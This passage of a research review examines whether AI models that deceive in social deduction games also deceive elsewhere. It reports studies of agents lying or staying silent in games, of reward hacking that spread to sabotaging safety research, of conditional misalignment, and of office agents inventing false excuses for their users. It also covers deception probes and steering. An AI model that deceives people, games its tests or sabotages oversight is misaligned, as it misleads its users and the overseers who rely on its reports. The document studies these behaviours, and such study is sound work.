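Eight recent models played 392 of these games, and the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of them. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet, which was a large part of what Grok did. Claude Opus 5's behaviour would also count under a narrower definition, because it suggested the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its games.

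The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. Claude Opus 5's rate dropped to 18%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 90% to zero. Casey and colleagues think the rates fell because the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself. Grok often responded by denying that it knew anything. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5's rate changed by more than ten percentage points, falling from 100% to 76%.

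Both versions were games with the same scoring, so the game setting can't explain the drop from 90% to zero. The likelihood of being asked a direct question may matter more. Role-play could still explain the deception, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its score and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret, which a model could reasonably take as permission to mislead.

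### Training on one kind of misconduct and testing for others

Researchers have to train a model on one thing and test it on another to show that its behaviour in one setting caused its behaviour in the other, because comparing the two can't establish cause. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026). The same paper cites a finding that making 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%.

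In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways.

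One explanation is that permission changes what the behaviour implies about the model. If training rewards a false statement that nobody allowed, the simplest account is that the model is the kind of system that deceives people, which applies everywhere. If the instructions allowed the statement, it fits just as well that the model is doing what the task calls for, which has no consequences for other tasks. The rules of Werewolf allow lying, so if this explanation is right, training on Werewolf should spread less dishonesty than training on forbidden lies would.

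Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then tested the model in situations where it could misbehave. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by inventing a compliance violation by a human colleague. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall, but those whose instructions had said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team's replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the protection may depend on the model or the details of the training.

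Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. The researchers think the documents failed because they had to override the link the model had already learned between cheating and bad character. That link is probably weaker for lying in Werewolf, since people mostly write about such lying as fun. But the result is a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself, because a model might call bluffing harmless and still become less honest after training to bluff.

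Permission may also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The trained model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7% of its answers were harmful when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class.

Another of their experiments is closer to a game, because the models had permission to lie. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under instructions to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. They then asked it unrelated questions. Under the original instructions, 12% of its answers were harmful if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 22% if it had trained on another model's. The version trained on its own answers gave no harmful answers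 under similar but innocent instructions, or under instructions to answer trivia correctly.

So permitted lying did spread, but mainly to settings with some reminder of the permission. If game training works the same way, a model trained on Werewolf might pass an ordinary honesty test but misbehave in a committee meeting with rival factions and a final vote. This guess extrapolates from trivia to games, and Dubiński and colleagues measured harmful answers in general, not lies specifically. Still, it suggests testing models in settings that resemble the games they were trained on.

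### Internal signals of deception

If a model uses the same internal machinery to lie in a game and elsewhere, a detector built in one setting should work in the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested this with probes. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They took 5,120 of these numbers, x, from a middle layer of Phi-4, an open model, and used labelled examples to find the weights w and the constant b in

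probability of deception = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

The researchers trained the probe on examples from an existing set of contrasting honest and dishonest text that had nothing to do with Among Us, then applied it to the game. It scored 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for outright lies, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.99 means that if you pick one deceptive and one non-deceptive action at random, the probe gives the deceptive one the higher probability of being deceptive 99% of the time.

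The probe may have detected the model's assigned role rather than a common signal of deception. Nearly all the deceptive actions came from impostors, whose instructions tell them that they are impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility. Probes trained on dishonesty also failed to tell true from false answers in a set of factual questions where nobody had told the model to deceive. The researchers' explanation is that the model wasn't trying to deceive there, which is plausible, but a probe that responds to the model playing a dishonest character would produce the same results. A better test would use lies that no instruction called for.

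We learn more from changing the signal than from reading it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), pushing the internal activity of Among Us impostors towards honesty while they played cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with one method and 20% with another. Casey and colleagues used the first method on Qwen3.6 27B, with an honesty direction derived from questions outside games. As they pushed harder, the share of games in which the informed agent deceived the others fell from 86% to 67%, 35%, 4% and finally zero. Training the model to answer honestly, also outside games, reduced the share to 6%.

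Honesty learned elsewhere therefore carried over to a game. If lying in games were entirely separate from lying elsewhere, these methods shouldn't have worked. However, the two studies share some authors, and an earlier attempt was less successful. When Golechha and Garriga-Alonso steered Llama 3.3 70B along different internal features in Among Us, its impostors either carried on as before or started to produce nonsense. The successful results also concern only the transfer of honesty into games, and dishonesty might not transfer out of them as easily.

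### The same pressures without a game

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026) describes a simulated office where nobody has a secret role or a score. Four employees let AI agents divide up the week's work through a chat program. One task needs a data scientist to work with Bob, and the other needs one to work with Dan. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, are both better prepared for the task with Bob, but each has told friends in private messages that she avoids him because he has harassed her. Their agents can read those messages but have instructions not to reveal anything private, while Dan's agent keeps asking for reasons.

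Alice's agent can invent a reason for declining the task with Bob, reveal the real reason, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the task. Only refusing to explain and giving in are honest and also keep the real reason private, but refusing may leave the work unassigned, and giving in means Alice has to work with Bob.

The researchers ran 70 of these negotiations with seven open models, which gave them 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

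- 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was especially well prepared for the other task. In 20 of these cases the agent had recognised in its private reasoning that the claim was false.
- 66 said nothing specifically false but offered some true consideration as if it were the real reason.
- 28 didn't deceive anyone. Most of these declined to explain.

All this effort achieved little, since only 16 of the 70 negotiations filled both tasks.

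Agents that noticed a problem with a claim usually found a reason to dismiss the problem. One reasoned that calling Carol strong for the task would contradict the evidence, but later decided that it was "not a lie". About 30 of 100 agents made false claims in each version of that test, with and without an added instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf. The number that did so without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16 with the instruction, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

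Instructions to keep information confidential made agents much less likely to reveal secrets and somewhat more likely to deceive. Without such an instruction, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 59% deceived. These figures were 29% and 76% with the standard instruction, and 1% and 69% with a stronger one. So some of the deception came from the instruction to keep a secret, but most agents deceived even without it.

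Two of the models in this study also played Casey and colleagues' game. Claude Opus 5 deceived in all of its standard games. In the office, 4 of its 20 agents made false claims and 11 misdirected. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of its games, and 9 of its 20 office agents made a deceptive statement. The percentages aren't comparable, because Casey and colleagues count silence as deception and Taraz and colleagues count it as honest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception also varied widely within each setting. In the game, it fell from 90% to zero when the other players knew that someone had the answer. In the office, it was much higher when a ready-made excuse was available. In that version, a colleague had asked Alice for a meeting at the only time Bob was free, and in 8 of 10 runs her agent accepted and then presented the meeting as fixed. That version also had stricter confidentiality instructions,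 which may explain part of the increase. Without a reason to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the meeting.

The office study counts against the idea that models deceive only in games, but it doesn't show that games taught them to deceive. These models had all learned from human writing, in which people often make polite excuses, and that could explain their behaviour both in games and in the office. Many people would also think it right to protect Alice from someone who had harassed her. Some models noticed that they might be in a test, so a defender of the role-play account could argue that they treated the office as another story. Taraz and colleagues make no claim about how often these models deceive in general, because all their results come from one scenario.

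### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on Werewolf, Diplomacy or poker and then measured its honesty in another setting. Several teams have done only the first step. Zhang and colleagues trained models on social deduction games but tested them on the same kinds of games, and *SPIRAL* trained models on poker but tested their reasoning. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) did measure honesty, but after training models on misaligned examples instead of games. It used a test called MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked normally.

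A test of whether deception carries over should mainly compare copies of one model, some trained only as wolves and others only as villagers. Both would get the same practice at talking and voting, but only the wolves would need to lie. The villagers might still learn to lie, since Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates trained to persuade also made up evidence, so the researchers would have to check the villagers' statements and penalise false ones. Another set of wolves could play by the same rules under a different description, such as a business meeting, with no mention of a game or of permission to lie. If those wolves became less honest elsewhere and the ordinary ones didn't, permission to lie would be what kept the ordinary wolves honest outside the game.

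Before testing honesty, the researchers would need to confirm that the wolves had learned to deceive, since Zhang and colleagues' results show that training for wins can fail. They could then measure ability by telling every copy to deceive someone in an unfamiliar setting and seeing which ones succeed. To measure inclination, they would use a test like MASK or the office scenario, where nobody asks for a lie. Some of those tests should include teams, accusations and votes, because Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that any problems may appear only when those features are present.

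An experiment would need about 290 independent questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between lying rates of 30% and 20%. It would also need several training runs, because results can vary widely between runs by chance. If the wolves then lied on 30% of the questions and the villagers on 20%, that would be good evidence that the inclination to deceive carries over. If both lied on 20% but the wolves fooled more people when told to deceive, only the ability would have carried over.
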